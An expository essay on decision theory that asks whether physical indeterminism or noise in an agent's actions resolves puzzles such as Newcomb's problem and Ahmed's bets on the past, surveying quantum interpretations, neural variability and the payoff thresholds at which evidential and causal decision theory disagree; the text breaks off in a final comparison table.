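# Does Physical Indeterminism Rescue Decision Theory from the Puzzles of Determinism?

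## The determinism puzzles and the argument from action noise

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Most decision theorists broadly agree that the agent should average the values of each available action's possible outcomes, weighted by probability, and take the action with the best average. They disagree about which probabilities to use. This disagreement is hard to settle in imagined cases where the agent could not, in some sense, have acted otherwise, either because the past and the laws of nature fix its action or because it already knows for certain what it will do. In some of these cases a respectable theory appears to recommend an absurd action, and in others it makes no recommendation.

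One reply to all these puzzles is that they apply to no real agent, because no real agent's actions are perfectly fixed. Brains and computers are physical and therefore noisy, so on this view a different action always has some small probability. The reply is hard to state exactly because words like "fixed" and "probability" have more than one meaning here.

### Determinism, chance and credence

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* starts from a looser version, in which the way things are at one time fixes what happens afterward. The looser version is enough for puzzles about choice, because they concern how the past fixes a present action. Newtonian mechanics is the usual example of a deterministic theory.

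Physical indeterminism is the thesis that the laws of nature and the past leave some events open, giving them only chances. A chance is the objective probability that the laws and the past give an event, whatever anybody believes about it. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, a radioactive atom has a chance of one half of decaying within its half-life, and nothing in its history settles whether it will. If determinism holds, every event has a chance of either 0 or 1.

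Credence is an agent's degree of confidence in a proposition, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). If a coin has already landed under somebody's hand, the chance of heads is now 0 or 1, but anyone who hasn't looked should have a credence of 0.5 in heads. Similarly, a woman in a deterministic world may have a chance of exactly 1 of taking the train tomorrow but a credence of only 0.7 that she will, because she knows too little about her own brain. Conversely, an overconfident person can have a credence of 1 in something whose chance is lower.

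Decision theories also need credences on a supposition. The standard kind is conditional probability, the credence in B given A:

Cr(B | A) = Cr(A and B) / Cr(A)

If a student thinks it 50% likely that she will study, and 45% likely that she will study and pass, then her credence in passing given that she studies is 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9. When Cr(A) is 0, the formula becomes 0/0, which is undefined.

A counterfactual conditional, "if I did A, B would follow", expresses another kind of supposition. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the difference with Nazi Germany's attempts to build nuclear weapons. If we suppose that the attempts did in fact succeed in 1944, we conclude that something, perhaps sabotage, stopped Hitler from using the weapons, because we know he never did. Conditional probability works this way, by adding the supposition to everything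 we already believe and then adjusting. If we ask instead what would have happened if the attempts had succeeded, the answer is that Hitler would probably have used the weapons. Here we imagine a world like ours up to 1944, change as little as possible to let the attempts succeed, and let events run on under the usual laws. Philosophers write the counterfactual conditional as A □→ B.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

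Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule to choose the action with the best expected outcome, given the news that you perform it. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to choose the action with the best expected causal consequences, holding fixed what the action cannot affect. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, treats both as versions of a single idea, which Elga credits to James Joyce. To value an option, the agent supposes that it takes the option, works out how probable each possible result then is, and uses those probabilities as weights in averaging what the results are worth. The theories differ over the kind of supposition. Write U(O) for the value, or utility, of an outcome O, and let the sums run over all the outcomes that might occur:

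EDT: value of A = Σ Cr(O | A) × U(O)

CDT: value of A = Σ Cr(A □→ O) × U(O)

For most everyday choices the two formulas agree. In an example from Schwarz's textbook, a student gets a utility of 1 if she studies and passes, −8 if she studies and fails, 5 if she passes without studying and −2 if she fails without studying. Her credence in passing is 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she doesn't. Studying has a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has a value of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. Both formulas give these values because studying makes her more likely to pass.

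Causal decision theorists have worked out their theory in several ways. The counterfactual formula goes back to Allan Gibbard and William Harper and to Robert Stalnaker. David Lewis preferred to begin with a list of hypotheses K about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does. The agent's credences in these hypotheses stay fixed while the action varies:

CDT, Lewis's version: value of A = Σ Cr(K) × Cr(O | A and K) × U(O)

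This formula sums over hypotheses as well as outcomes, and it again includes a conditional credence. If a hypothesis K rules out the action A, then "A and K" has a credence of 0, so the term for K is undefined.

### Newcomb's problem

EDT and CDT can recommend different actions when an action is evidence for something it does not cause. The physicist William Newcomb invented the standard case in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first discussion of it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, or left it empty if it predicted two-boxing. The agent knows all this and wants as much money as possible.

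Let r be the reliability of the prediction, meaning the probability that it matches the action, given whichever action the agent takes. Schwarz works the case through with r = 0.95. In dollars, EDT gives:

One-boxing: 0.95 × 1,000,000 + 0.05 × 0 = 950,000

Two-boxing: 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000

So under EDT the agent should take one box, but under CDT the agent should take both. The choice has no effect on the contents of the opaque box, so the agent uses the same credence p that the million is there to evaluate both options. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is and however good the predictor.

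The theories still disagree when the predictor is much less than 95% reliable. One-boxing has the higher evidential value when r × 1,000,000 exceeds (1 − r) × 1,000,000 + 1,000, which is true when r is greater than 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than a coin toss.

Philosophers have argued about the case for more than fifty years. One-boxers point to the record, in which people who took one box nearly always left with a million and people who took both nearly always left with a thousand. On the evidential reasoning, as Isaacs and Levinstein summarize it in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, one-boxing is strong evidence of getting the million, and two-boxing is strong evidence of getting only the thousand. Two-boxers answer that the predictor made the one-boxers rich before they chose. Similarly, people who fly business class are richer than people who fly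 economy, but buying the ticket doesn't make them rich.

Schwarz also retells an argument about a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. If the box is empty, the friend will signal to take both, so that the agent at least gets the thousand. The friend will give the same signal if the box is full, so an agent who knows this in advance hardly needs the friend's advice.

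### When the action is fixed or foreseen

Causal and evidential decision theory disagree about Newcomb's problem even without determinism, since the predictor may be fallible. In other puzzles, the difficulty seems to come from the action itself being fixed.

Bets on the past or the laws exploit a weakness in the counterfactuals that CDT relies on. Let H describe the state of the world in 1900, let L state deterministic laws, and suppose that H and L together entail that an agent lowers its hand today. Then H, L and the claim that the agent raises its hand cannot all be true. McNamara explains in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that, on the standard theory of counterfactuals, if the agent raised its hand, either something would violate the laws or the distant past would be different. Schwarz's blog post *Decision-making under determinism* traces the difficulty to the logical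 point that the past and the laws are each outside the agent's causal control, but the action that follows from them together is not.

Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory is False* (2010) turned this into a case in which CDT favours a bet the agent is certain to lose. Ahmed later added a bet on whether a deterministic theory of physics is true. The bettor in the first case acts freely even though the past and the laws determine the bet, a combination called soft determinism. Without it, a decision theory would have no choice to assess.

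An agent must evaluate an action to reject it for a reason, but EDT cannot evaluate an action that the agent is certain it will not perform, because its formula would divide by the action's probability, which is zero. In the five-and-ten problem, for example, an agent that is certain it will take $5 cannot evaluate taking $10. Certainty about one's own action is enough to cause this problem, even without determinism.

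Infallible prediction is Newcomb's problem with r = 1. The outcomes "both boxes and $1,001,000" and "one box and nothing" now have probability zero, yet the case for two-boxing depends on comparisons that include them. Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can you control the past?* replaces the mysterious predictor with two copies of one deterministic program that receive exactly the same inputs. They play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by confessing, whatever the other does. In a typical version, both players get five years in prison if both confess and one year if both stay silent; if only one confesses, that player goes free and the other gets eight years. Exact copies cannot choose differently, so the only possible outcomes are five years each and one year each.

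### The argument from noise

The appeal to noise often comes up in passing. In an online forum thread about EDT and actions that never happen, one commenter suggested "adding random noise to your actions" and then letting the amount of noise go to zero, and went on to say, "In practice there aren't perfectly deterministic systems anyway." Adding noise is a mathematical device that anyone could apply to an idealised agent, but the remark about practice is a factual claim. A more ambitious argument starts from that claim and has four premises.

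1. Each of the determinism puzzles needs an action with a probability of exactly 0 or exactly 1.
2. Every real agent has some chance of acting otherwise.
3. Decision theory need not answer for agents that cannot exist.
4. Once there is noise in an agent's actions, the theories give sensible advice.

If all four are true, the puzzles are no objection to EDT or to CDT. "Action noise" means any source of variation that gives an agent a non-zero probability of each available action, such as physical chance, the agent's ignorance of what it will do, or a deliberately added randomising step.

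The cases themselves provide an obvious basis for the claim that the puzzles need a probability of exactly 0 or 1. EDT's formula fails only when the denominator is exactly zero. Carlsmith's twins have to be perfect copies with identical inputs. In the bets on the past and the laws, H and L entail the action, so there can be no exceptions. Newcomb's problem in its ordinary form is not a target of the argument, because it already works with a fallible predictor.

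If "chance" means objective chance, the premise that every real agent has some chance of acting otherwise is a claim about physics. It requires physical indeterminism that affects events like the movement of a hand or the output of a computer. People who use the argument sometimes seem to mean only that nobody can be completely sure what an agent will do. That is a claim about credence, and it could be true in a deterministic world.

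Premise 3 is about the purpose of decision theory. An engineer does not have to design bridges for a world without gravity, and by the same reasoning a theory of rational choice does not have to cover agents that the laws of nature forbid. Schwarz sees the subject differently. Schwarz grants that Newcomb's problem is science fiction and that nobody ever faces it, but says philosophers study it because it shows whether the norms of practical rationality involve causal notions at all.

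The argument needs premise 4, though people who use the argument usually leave it unstated. Excluding agents whose actions have a probability of exactly 1 still leaves agents whose action in a given situation has a probability of 0.999999, a condition we can call near-determinism. If EDT or CDT gave these agents advice as bad as it gives deterministic agents, the puzzles would remain, and real agents would face them. So the argument requires that noise improve the advice as well as change the description of the agent.

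The division by zero supports that assurance most clearly. Suppose an agent has a tiny probability ε of opening a drawer, and knows that the drawer contains $10. Its credence in finding $10, given that it opens the drawer, is ε/ε, which equals 1 for every ε above zero and is undefined only when ε = 0. Jessica Taylor likewise observes in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* that EDT agents' estimates for an action become accurate as soon as they assign it any nonzero probability.

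The forum commenter compared the trick to differentiation in calculus, where the slope of a curve at a single point looks like 0/0 but the ratio approaches a definite number as the interval shrinks. The commenter's one reservation was that the answer might depend on how one added the noise, which would be a problem for the method, but they thought this unlikely.

Much of the argument's appeal is that if a little noise solves the puzzles, nobody has to revise anything. Elga proves that no theory built on the general scheme of supposition can tell an agent both to endorse deterministic laws that the agent thinks more likely true than not and to "two-box" in a version of Newcomb's problem about the distant past. Causal decision theorists want both verdicts. Anyone who accepts the proof has to give up one of them or the scheme. Other repairs keep CDT but change its underlying assumptions. *Law-Abiding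 Causal Decision Theory*, by Timothy Luke Williamson and Alexander Sandgren, offers a choice between adding impossible worlds to the theory of counterfactuals and redescribing the troublesome bets.

Both camps can also use the argument, causal decision theorists to answer Ahmed's bets and evidential decision theorists to avoid the zero in the denominator. It fits the habit, learned from probability theory, of ignoring events of probability zero. Its physical premise also sounds like common sense, since hands shake, neurons misfire, and cosmic rays occasionally flip bits in computer memory.

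## What action noise is and whether every agent has it

The second premise of the argument from noise is that every real agent has some chance of acting otherwise. A process can vary unpredictably from one occasion to the next even if the past and the laws fix every detail of it. So shaking hands and misfiring neurons, which seem to support the premise, do so only if the past and the laws leave some of their variation undetermined.

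### Four kinds of noise

Objective chance is a feature of the laws of nature. Suppose a man is wavering between tea and coffee when a radioactive potassium atom in his brain decays and disturbs a neuron, which tips him toward coffee. If the laws gave the decay only a probability, then this is a case of physical indeterminism, because the past and the laws did not determine which drink he would choose.

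Ignorance of a determined outcome can look the same from outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a frictionless billiard table with a rounded obstacle. Every collision with the obstacle magnifies small differences in the ball's direction, so two almost identical shots soon follow very different paths. Systems with this sensitivity are called chaotic. A spectator predicting which quarter of the table the ball will be in after 30 seconds can do little better than a credence of 0.25 in each, even though Newton's laws and the shot have already determined the answer.

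A slip occurs when a disturbance between decision and movement makes an agent perform a different action from the one they decided on. For example, someone decides to press the left button, but a muscle twitches and they press the right button instead. Earlier physical events may have fully caused the twitch, so a slip alone is not evidence of physical indeterminism.

An agent who randomises deliberately lets another process settle the choice, as when a goalkeeper tosses a coin to decide which way to dive. Whether this involves physical indeterminism depends on the process. Persi Diaconis and two colleagues found that a coin lands the same way every time if the experimenter controls the start of the flip precisely enough. Most "random" numbers in software come from a deterministic calculation that begins with a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. A device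 that counts radioactive decays would supply objective chance if the decays really are chancy.

The argument depends on which kind of noise an agent has. EDT's formula contains credences, so an agent's uncertainty about what it will do is enough to make the denominator non-zero. But in Ahmed's bets, if a description H of the past and the laws L together entail the bettor's action, they do so however unsure the bettor is, and only objective chance would remove the entailment.

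### Error terms as unlisted causes

Models of behaviour often contain a term labelled "noise" or "error", and it is tempting to read the term as a chance. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, analyses decisions with structural equation models, in which every variable is a function of its direct causes and an error term. One example is the smoking lesion problem, where a genetic lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. The model has four equations:

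G := f_G(ε_G)

A := f_A(G, ε_A)

Y := f_Y(G, A, ε_Y)

U := f_U(A, Y, ε_U)

G represents whether a person has the lesion, A whether the person smokes, Y whether the person gets cancer, and U the person's utility. The sign := means that what is on the right causes what is on the left. Each ε is an error term. ε_A represents all the factors apart from the lesion that determine whether the person smokes, rather than a mistake.

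Suppose, with invented numbers, that ε_A is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that people without the lesion smoke whenever it is below 0.2. Then 20% of them smoke. But someone whose ε_A is 0.13 would smoke in every rerun with that value. Sjölander identifies an agent with one particular set of error values, so the 20% is the share of these agents who smoke, and no single agent in the model has a 20% chance of smoking.

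*A Primer on Causal Analysis* (2018) describes structural equation models as models of a deterministic world, in which uncertainty comes from unmeasured variables. *Causal programming* (2018) likewise attributes randomness to the analyst's ignorance. The mathematics doesn't require this reading. A modeller could let ε_A include a quantum event that nothing determined, and the equations would look the same. So if a model with a noise term fits people's behaviour well, that is no evidence for or against premise 2.

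Variation across a population can also disappear when its members reason alike. Sjölander proves that followers of EDT with accurate beliefs about their population all take the same action, because EDT uses only population averages, which are the same for everyone. If the whole population were like this, nobody would take the other action, and the average utility of the people who take it would again be 0/0.

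### Whether the laws leave anything open

Radioactive decay is a matter of chance only on the usual reading of quantum mechanics. Physicists normally regard the theory's basic law, the Schrödinger equation, as deterministic. It governs the wavefunction, the mathematical description of a system's quantum state. For a radioactive atom, it gives a superposition, or combination, of "decayed" and "intact", but an observer only ever finds one or the other. Physicists disagree about how a superposition gives way to a single result, and whether the theory is indeterministic depends on the answer.

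In collapse theories, a quantum system sometimes stops following the Schrödinger equation and collapses to a single result, and the laws give each possible result only a probability. The Copenhagen interpretation, the textbook view, ties collapse to measurement. Later theories treat it as a spontaneous physical process that needs no observer. Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber proposed a rate of about 10⁻¹⁶ per second for a single particle, or one collapse in roughly 300 million years. An object with 10²³ particles would undergo about ten million collapses a second, which would explain why nobody sees a table in two places at once. If a collapse theory is true, the world is physically indeterministic.

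Bohmian mechanics, which David Bohm published in 1952, has no collapse. Particles have definite positions at all times, and a "guiding equation" fixes how they move:

velocity = probability current / probability density

The wavefunction supplies both quantities on the right. The time at which an atom decays therefore depends on the exact starting positions of its particles, which nobody can know precisely enough to predict the decay. The probabilities reflect ignorance, as they did for the billiard ball. If the starting positions follow the usual quantum probabilities, the theory's predictions match those of standard quantum mechanics. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that Bohmians do not yet have an alternative to the quantum field theories of modern particle physics, and that John Bell's extension of Bohm's theory to such fields is indeterministic.

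In the Everett, or many-worlds, theory, the wavefunction always follows the Schrödinger equation. Both results occur, in different branches of the world, and an observer in each branch sees only one. The man in the earlier example would drink coffee in one branch and tea in another. The past and the laws fix the whole set of branches, so the theory is deterministic overall, but the results look random inside a branch. H and L would entail that both drinks get drunk, which is not the entailment that creates the problem for Ahmed's bettor. Whether the man had a chance of drinking tea depends on whether a branch's weight in the wavefunction counts as a chance.

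Some philosophers allow objective probabilities even in a deterministic world. They hold that the laws of nature are just the best summary of everything that happens, and that this summary might include statistical laws alongside deterministic ones. Someone who uses "chance" in this wider sense can accept both determinism and premise 2. The deterministic laws would still entail the bettor's action, though, so this kind of chance doesn't help with Ahmed's bets.

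Experiments have narrowed the options but have not settled which is correct. Spontaneous collapse would jostle charged particles and make them emit faint X-rays. In *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT*, Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues (2025) looked for this radiation with an underground dark matter detector in Italy that holds 5.9 tonnes of liquid xenon. They found no significant excess over the expected background. For the best-known collapse model, this means the collapse rate divided by the square of the collapse's length scale must be below 3.0 × 10⁻³ per second per square metre. The values that Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber suggested, 10⁻¹⁶ per second and 10⁻⁷ metres, give 10⁻², more than three times that limit. This was the first experiment to exclude those values. Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues assumed that the random disturbance at each moment is independent of earlier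 ones, so versions of the model without that assumption remain open.

In 2025 a team at the University of Twente tested Bohmian mechanics by sending light along a channel into a region that a classical particle would have too little energy to enter. From the rate at which the light passed into a second, parallel channel, they inferred speeds of thousands of kilometres per second, whereas the guiding equation makes the particles almost stationary there. Drezet, Lazarovici and Nabet (2025), in *Comment on "Energy-speed relationship of quantum particles challenges Bohmian mechanics"*, replied that Bohmian mechanics predicts the same densities of light in the two channels as standard quantum mechanics, so the experiment could not contradict one theory without contradicting the other. Three of the experimenters, Klaers, Sharoglazova and Puplauskis (2025), in *Reaffirming a Challenge to Bohmian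 Mechanics*, grant the point about densities. They dispute only the guiding equation, and construct a different Bohmian model that agrees with their speeds. Neither side thinks the experiment refutes theories with definite particle paths.

Opinion among physicists is just as divided. More than 1,100 researchers who work with quantum mechanics replied to a *Nature* survey. According to Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, 36% favoured the Copenhagen interpretation, 15% many worlds, 7% Bohmian mechanics and 4% spontaneous collapse. Another 17% favoured "epistemic" interpretations, on which the theory describes only our information about the world. Only 24% thought their favourite was correct. A poll can't settle the matter, but 22% preferred many worlds or Bohmian mechanics, which are both deterministic, so we shouldn't treat premise 2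 as established physics.

### Variability in neurons and movement

Even if the laws leave some events open, premise 2 is true only if those events affect what agents do.

Brain activity is variable. A neuron passes a signal to its neighbour by releasing chemicals at a junction called a synapse, and the release often fails. Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, give a success rate of about 50% for one type of connection in slices of brain tissue, and an estimate of about 10% for the same connection in a living brain. The timing of neurons' electrical pulses, or spikes, also varies. A common measure of this is the standard deviation of the intervals between spikes divided by the average interval, which is 0 for regular firing and 1 when spikes arrive at random. *Intrinsic chaos control in cortical circuits* (2026) puts it at 0.7 to 1.0 in living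 animals and 0.1 to 0.3 in isolated tissue.

*Systematic analysis of the contributions of stochastic voltage gated channels to neuronal noise* (2014) lists three possible sources of such variability: activity elsewhere in the nervous system that the experimenter doesn't observe, chaos in the network, and biophysical noise within the cells. The first two don't require physical indeterminism. For the third, *A consensus layer V pyramidal neuron can sustain interpulse-interval coding* (2017) reports that the irregular arrival of signals at synapses matters most, followed by noise from ion channels, the proteins that let electric current in and out of the cell. Ion channels open and close because heat jostles them. In classical physics, heat is the motion of a vast number of molecules, which is fully determined although nobody can track it. If the collisions are partly a matter of quantum chance,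 whether the noise is truly undetermined depends on how the disagreement about collapse is resolved.

Nolte and colleagues separated noise from chaos in a simulation of 31,346 neurons from a rat's cortex. They saved the complete state of the network and ran it forward twice with different random numbers. Within 20 milliseconds, the neurons' voltages in the two runs were more than half as far apart as in unrelated runs. The researchers then made the network deterministic by fixing the random numbers, and added one extra spike to one neuron. The runs with and without the spike still diverged, but more slowly. So a deterministic network can turn a tiny difference in its starting state into large differences in activity.

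The same experiment suggests that a chaotic network could magnify a quantum event enough to matter. But the disturbances in the simulation were an extra spike and a small current into every neuron, both enormous compared with a change in one atom. Chaos is also much harder to find in systems that obey the Schrödinger equation than in classical ones. Many physicists who accept indeterminism agree that quantum randomness usually averages out in large objects, but they hold that it is sometimes the reason a coin toss or a hard drive does not repeat itself. Neuroscientists mostly attribute the variability they measure to heat, chaos and unobserved inputs. Chaos alone may not explain it, since a chaotic input in the 2026 model of the visual cortex produced a spike variability of only 0.27, well below the level in living animals.

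A neuron or a network can still be reliable when its parts are variable. *Neural variability, or lack thereof* (2013) reports that neurons in a dish respond to a fluctuating current with a precision of about a millisecond or better, and that deterministic models predict their spikes accurately. Synaptic noise probably averages out when a neuron adds up signals from many synapses. In the rat simulation, even weak signals from the thalamus, which relays information from the senses, briefly overcame the chaos and produced spikes reliable to the millisecond.

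Human movement varies too, even when the person sees and hears the same thing each time. *Neural structure of a sensory decoder for motor control* (2022) describes the best-known pattern, Fitts's law, as variation that grows in proportion to a movement's speed or size. Muscle force also fluctuates more when the muscle pulls harder. *Visuo-manual tracking* (2017) traces these fluctuations, at frequencies up to 20 cycles per second, to the motor neurons that drive the muscle. *Context-dependence of deterministic and nondeterministic contributions to closed-loop steering control* (2024) separates people's systematic steering responses from the irregular remainder, which was strongest at about one cycle per second. The researchers attributed most of this remainder to noise in vision.

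These findings are about how far a movement deviates from its usual path, whereas premise 2 is about taking a different action. A person who prefers $10 to $5 may reach for the $10 a thousand times without ever repeating the same pattern of neural spikes or the same hand path.

### Some chance and enough chance

A one-in-a-trillion chance of acting otherwise satisfies premise 2. If the laws are indeterministic, chances of that order or smaller are common, because quantum particles can "tunnel" through barriers that no classical particle could cross. Few movements of a hand would then have a chance of exactly zero. But an agent that made one choice every second, with a one-in-a-trillion chance of acting otherwise each time, would act otherwise about once in 32,000 years. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a world that is deterministic except that a particle appears from nowhere once every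 thousand years in a region a thousand light-years in radius. Determinism would be false in that world, but the world would still be "deterministic enough" to raise all the usual worries about free action.

The chance of a different action can be tiny even when the variation in movement is easy to see. Suppose a person's finger lands around the middle of the intended button with a standard deviation of 0.5 centimetres, and the wrong button begins 5 centimetres away. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the probability of hitting the wrong button is about 8 × 10⁻²⁴. With a standard deviation of 2.5 centimetres, it rises to about 2%. People also press wrong buttons because they misread a label or lose concentration, so the first figure is surely too low. Engineers design digital computers to suppress small disturbances, which makes a computer's chance of acting otherwise smaller still.

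How much noise is enough depends on the puzzle. In Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, suppose noise lowers the reliability r from 1 to 0.999999999999, whichever action the agent takes. Every outcome now has a nonzero probability, but EDT's value for one-boxing falls from $1,000,000 by only a ten-thousandth of a cent, and CDT still recommends taking both boxes. EDT would change its recommendation only if noise lowered r below 0.5005.

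When the noise occurs also matters, because an event's chance depends on the time from which it is measured. Suppose that a quantum event in 1950 led, through a long series of ordinary causes, to a bettor's birth. Everything the bettor does was open given the state of the world in 1900, but the bettor's action may have a chance of 1, or so close to 1 that nobody could tell the difference, given the state of the world one second before the bet. A bet on the past can be about that last second just as easily as about 1900, and the noise from 1950 doesn't make the action any less certain given the later state.

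## Bets on the past when the past only makes an action likely

Ahmed offers a second bet on the past, in which the past only makes the bettor's action likely. He uses it to answer a reply he foresaw, the argument from noise. According to that argument, his bets are a problem for CDT only if the past and the laws completely fix what the bettor does, so even a tiny chance of acting otherwise would remove the problem.

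### The deterministic bet

In Ahmed's story, Billy offers Suzie two bets on a proposition P. She accepts the first by raising her hand and the second by lowering it, and she has to do one or the other. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she now lowers her hand. Suzie knows what P is and is certain that determinism is true.

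| | P is true (the past determined lowering) | P is false (the past determined raising) |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Lower hand | wins $1 | loses $10 |

P concerns the distant past and the actual laws, and Suzie can't affect either. On the standard theory of counterfactuals, the world would have had the same history until shortly before now whichever way she moved her hand. So P would be true if she raised it just in case P would be true if she lowered it, and CDT has to use the same credence p in P to evaluate both actions:

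Raising: p × 10 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 11p − 1

Lowering: p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−10) = 11p − 10

CDT recommends raising, because it is $9 better whatever p is. But if Suzie raises her hand, then the past determined that she would raise it, so P is false and she loses $1. If she lowers her hand, P is true and she wins $1. The $10 prize and the $10 loss, which made raising look better, can't happen. EDT gives them no weight, because Cr(P | raising) is 0 and Cr(P | lowering) is 1, so raising is worth −$1 and lowering $1.

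Ahmed thinks it is obvious that Suzie should lower her hand. Billy could repeat the offer and take as much money as he liked from anyone who kept raising their hand. Ahmed also points out that a hand-raiser could win only if the laws of nature failed, so raising her hand amounts to betting $1 at 10 to 1 that the laws will fail, and Suzie is certain they won't.

A causal decision theorist might object that the table should leave out the two impossible outcomes. Only a loss of $1 and a gain of $1 would remain, and CDT would recommend lowering. Ahmed replies that CDT doesn't allow these outcomes to be left out. Before she decides, Suzie has some credence that P is true, and under CDT that credence stays the same when she supposes that she raises her hand. Reducing it to zero would mean treating her action as evidence about the past, as EDT does.

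Another response is that Suzie's action does affect the past. On the agency theory of causation, one event causes another if the two are still correlated when someone freely manipulates the first. What Suzie does with her hand would then be a cause of the state of the world in 10 million BC, and CDT would tell her to lower it. But under determinism, every action would be a cause of all its own determining causes, and Ahmed doubts that a theory with this consequence is about causation at all.

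### Schwarz's doubts about the wording

Schwarz thinks that some of the case's force comes from Ahmed's wording. The blog post *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, a commentary on Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, distinguishes several propositions that Suzie might be betting on. Ahmed's first, informal version is that the past *causes* Suzie to lower her hand. This can be true only if she does lower it, so she can make it false by raising it. So if the bet is on this proposition, CDT agrees with Ahmed that she should lower her hand.

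The phrase "the actual laws" creates a subtler problem. Schwarz imagines a bet that everything is just as it actually is, which pays $1, and a bet against the same proposition, which pays $10 if it wins. The first bet can't lose. But if someone who took it had taken the second instead, their choice would have been different from how it actually is, so the second bet would have won. By this reasoning CDT advises people to bet against a logical truth. Schwarz's explanation is that "actually" is ambiguous. It refers to whatever world turns out to be real when we ask which bet is safe, but to the world we are in when we imagine what would have happened in a different one. On the first reading, Ahmed's P is again something Suzie can control.

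Schwarz also asks how Billy finds out who has won. If Billy infers the past by watching Suzie's hand, then her payoff depends on her hand, and under CDT she should again lower it.

Schwarz's own version avoids these problems. Under one particular system of laws, certain states of the world thousands of years ago would lead an agent to lower its hand now. The agent strongly wants the world to have been in one of those states, but it also enjoys raising its hand. CDT probably recommends raising it in this version, but the advice is less obviously bad.

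### The stochastic bet

Some causal decision theorists might say that Suzie has no free choice if the past determines what she does, so that CDT has no advice to give her. Ahmed's answer is a bet under stochastic, or indeterministic, laws. Let Q describe the state of the world at some time in the distant past. The laws and Suzie's evidence make her 80% confident that Q is true if she lowers her hand, and 80% confident that Q is false if she raises it. The stakes are now $3 and $1:

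| | Q is true | Q is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | wins $3 | loses $1 |
| Lower hand | wins $1 | loses $3 |

Suzie can't affect whether Q is true, so CDT uses a single credence q in Q for both actions. Raising is worth 3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1, and lowering is worth q − 3(1 − q) = 4q − 3. Raising comes out $2 better whatever q is. EDT uses the conditional credences:

Raising: 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.20

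Lowering: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−3) = 0.20

If a thousand people in Suzie's position raised their hands, about 800 would lose $1 and about 200 would win $3, so they would lose about $200 in total. A thousand people who lowered their hands would gain about $200 in total.

So the conflict between the theories doesn't depend on determinism. The first premise of the argument from noise, that each puzzle needs a probability of exactly 0 or 1, is false of bets on the past. Noise even makes CDT's recommendation easier to derive, because all four outcomes are now possible and nobody can object to including them. Also, supposing that Suzie acts differently doesn't require a violation of the laws or a different past.

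The stochastic bet also avoids most of Schwarz's worries about wording. Q can simply describe an ancient state of the world, without mentioning causation or the actual laws. And Billy can no longer tell for certain from Suzie's hand whether Q is true, so he would need a record of the past to settle the bet.

A causal decision theorist could still say that CDT doesn't apply to agents under laws of this kind. But Ahmed points out that any scientific evidence for such laws, or for determinism, would then be evidence that CDT doesn't apply to us. He thinks a decision theory should cover the choices people face, whether or not those choices are free in some demanding sense.

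### How reliable the match must be

Ahmed generalises the result in a footnote. Let the stakes be x dollars and 1 dollar, so that raising wins x or loses 1, and lowering wins 1 or loses x. Let r be the probability that the past state matches the action, given whichever action Suzie takes. Under CDT, raising is better than lowering by x − 1 dollars whether or not Q is true, so CDT recommends raising whenever x is greater than 1. For EDT:

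Raising: (1 − r)x − r

Lowering: r − (1 − r)x

Each value is the negative of the other, so EDT recommends lowering whenever r is greater than (1 − r)x. The two theories therefore conflict whenever

r / (1 − r) > x > 1

For any r above one half, r / (1 − r) is greater than 1, so we can choose an x between 1 and that ratio. With r = 0.8 the ratio is 4, and Ahmed's x = 3 falls between 1 and 4. With r = 0.51 the ratio is about 1.04, and a bet with x = 1.02 works. The theories then disagree over about two cents, but Billy could multiply all the stakes by a million. Such a bet is impossible only at r = 0.5, where the action is no evidence about the past.

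The same inequality gives the reliability a particular bet needs, r > x / (x + 1). The original stakes have x = 10, so r must be above 10/11, or about 91%. Noise would make EDT agree with CDT about that bet only if the past state failed to match the action more than one time in eleven. Most agents are much less noisy than that when they choose between two simple movements.

Newcomb's problem needs a much less reliable match, and a small change to Ahmed's bet shows why. Add $10 to every payoff, which makes no difference to either theory's advice. Lowering now pays $11 or nothing, and raising pays $20 or $9. This has the structure of Newcomb's problem, with an $11 prize that depends on the past and a $9 bonus for raising. If the prize is M and the bonus is k, EDT recommends giving up the bonus when

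r > 1/2 + k / (2M)

The bonus in Newcomb's problem is a thousandth of the prize, so its threshold is only 50.05%. In Ahmed's bet, the bonus is nearly as large as the prize.

Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper (2017), in *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?*, describe a version of Newcomb's problem that somebody could stage. A personality test taken two days earlier replaces the predictor. The closed box contains $1,000 or nothing, and the open box contains $50. Koberinski and colleagues suppose that the tester's record supports a credence of at least 0.6 in a correct prediction. Even a test this mediocre is reliable enough, because the theories disagree at any reliability above 52.5%.

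| Problem | Prize that depends on the past | Bonus | Reliability needed for a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed's original bet | $11 | $9 | above 90.9% |
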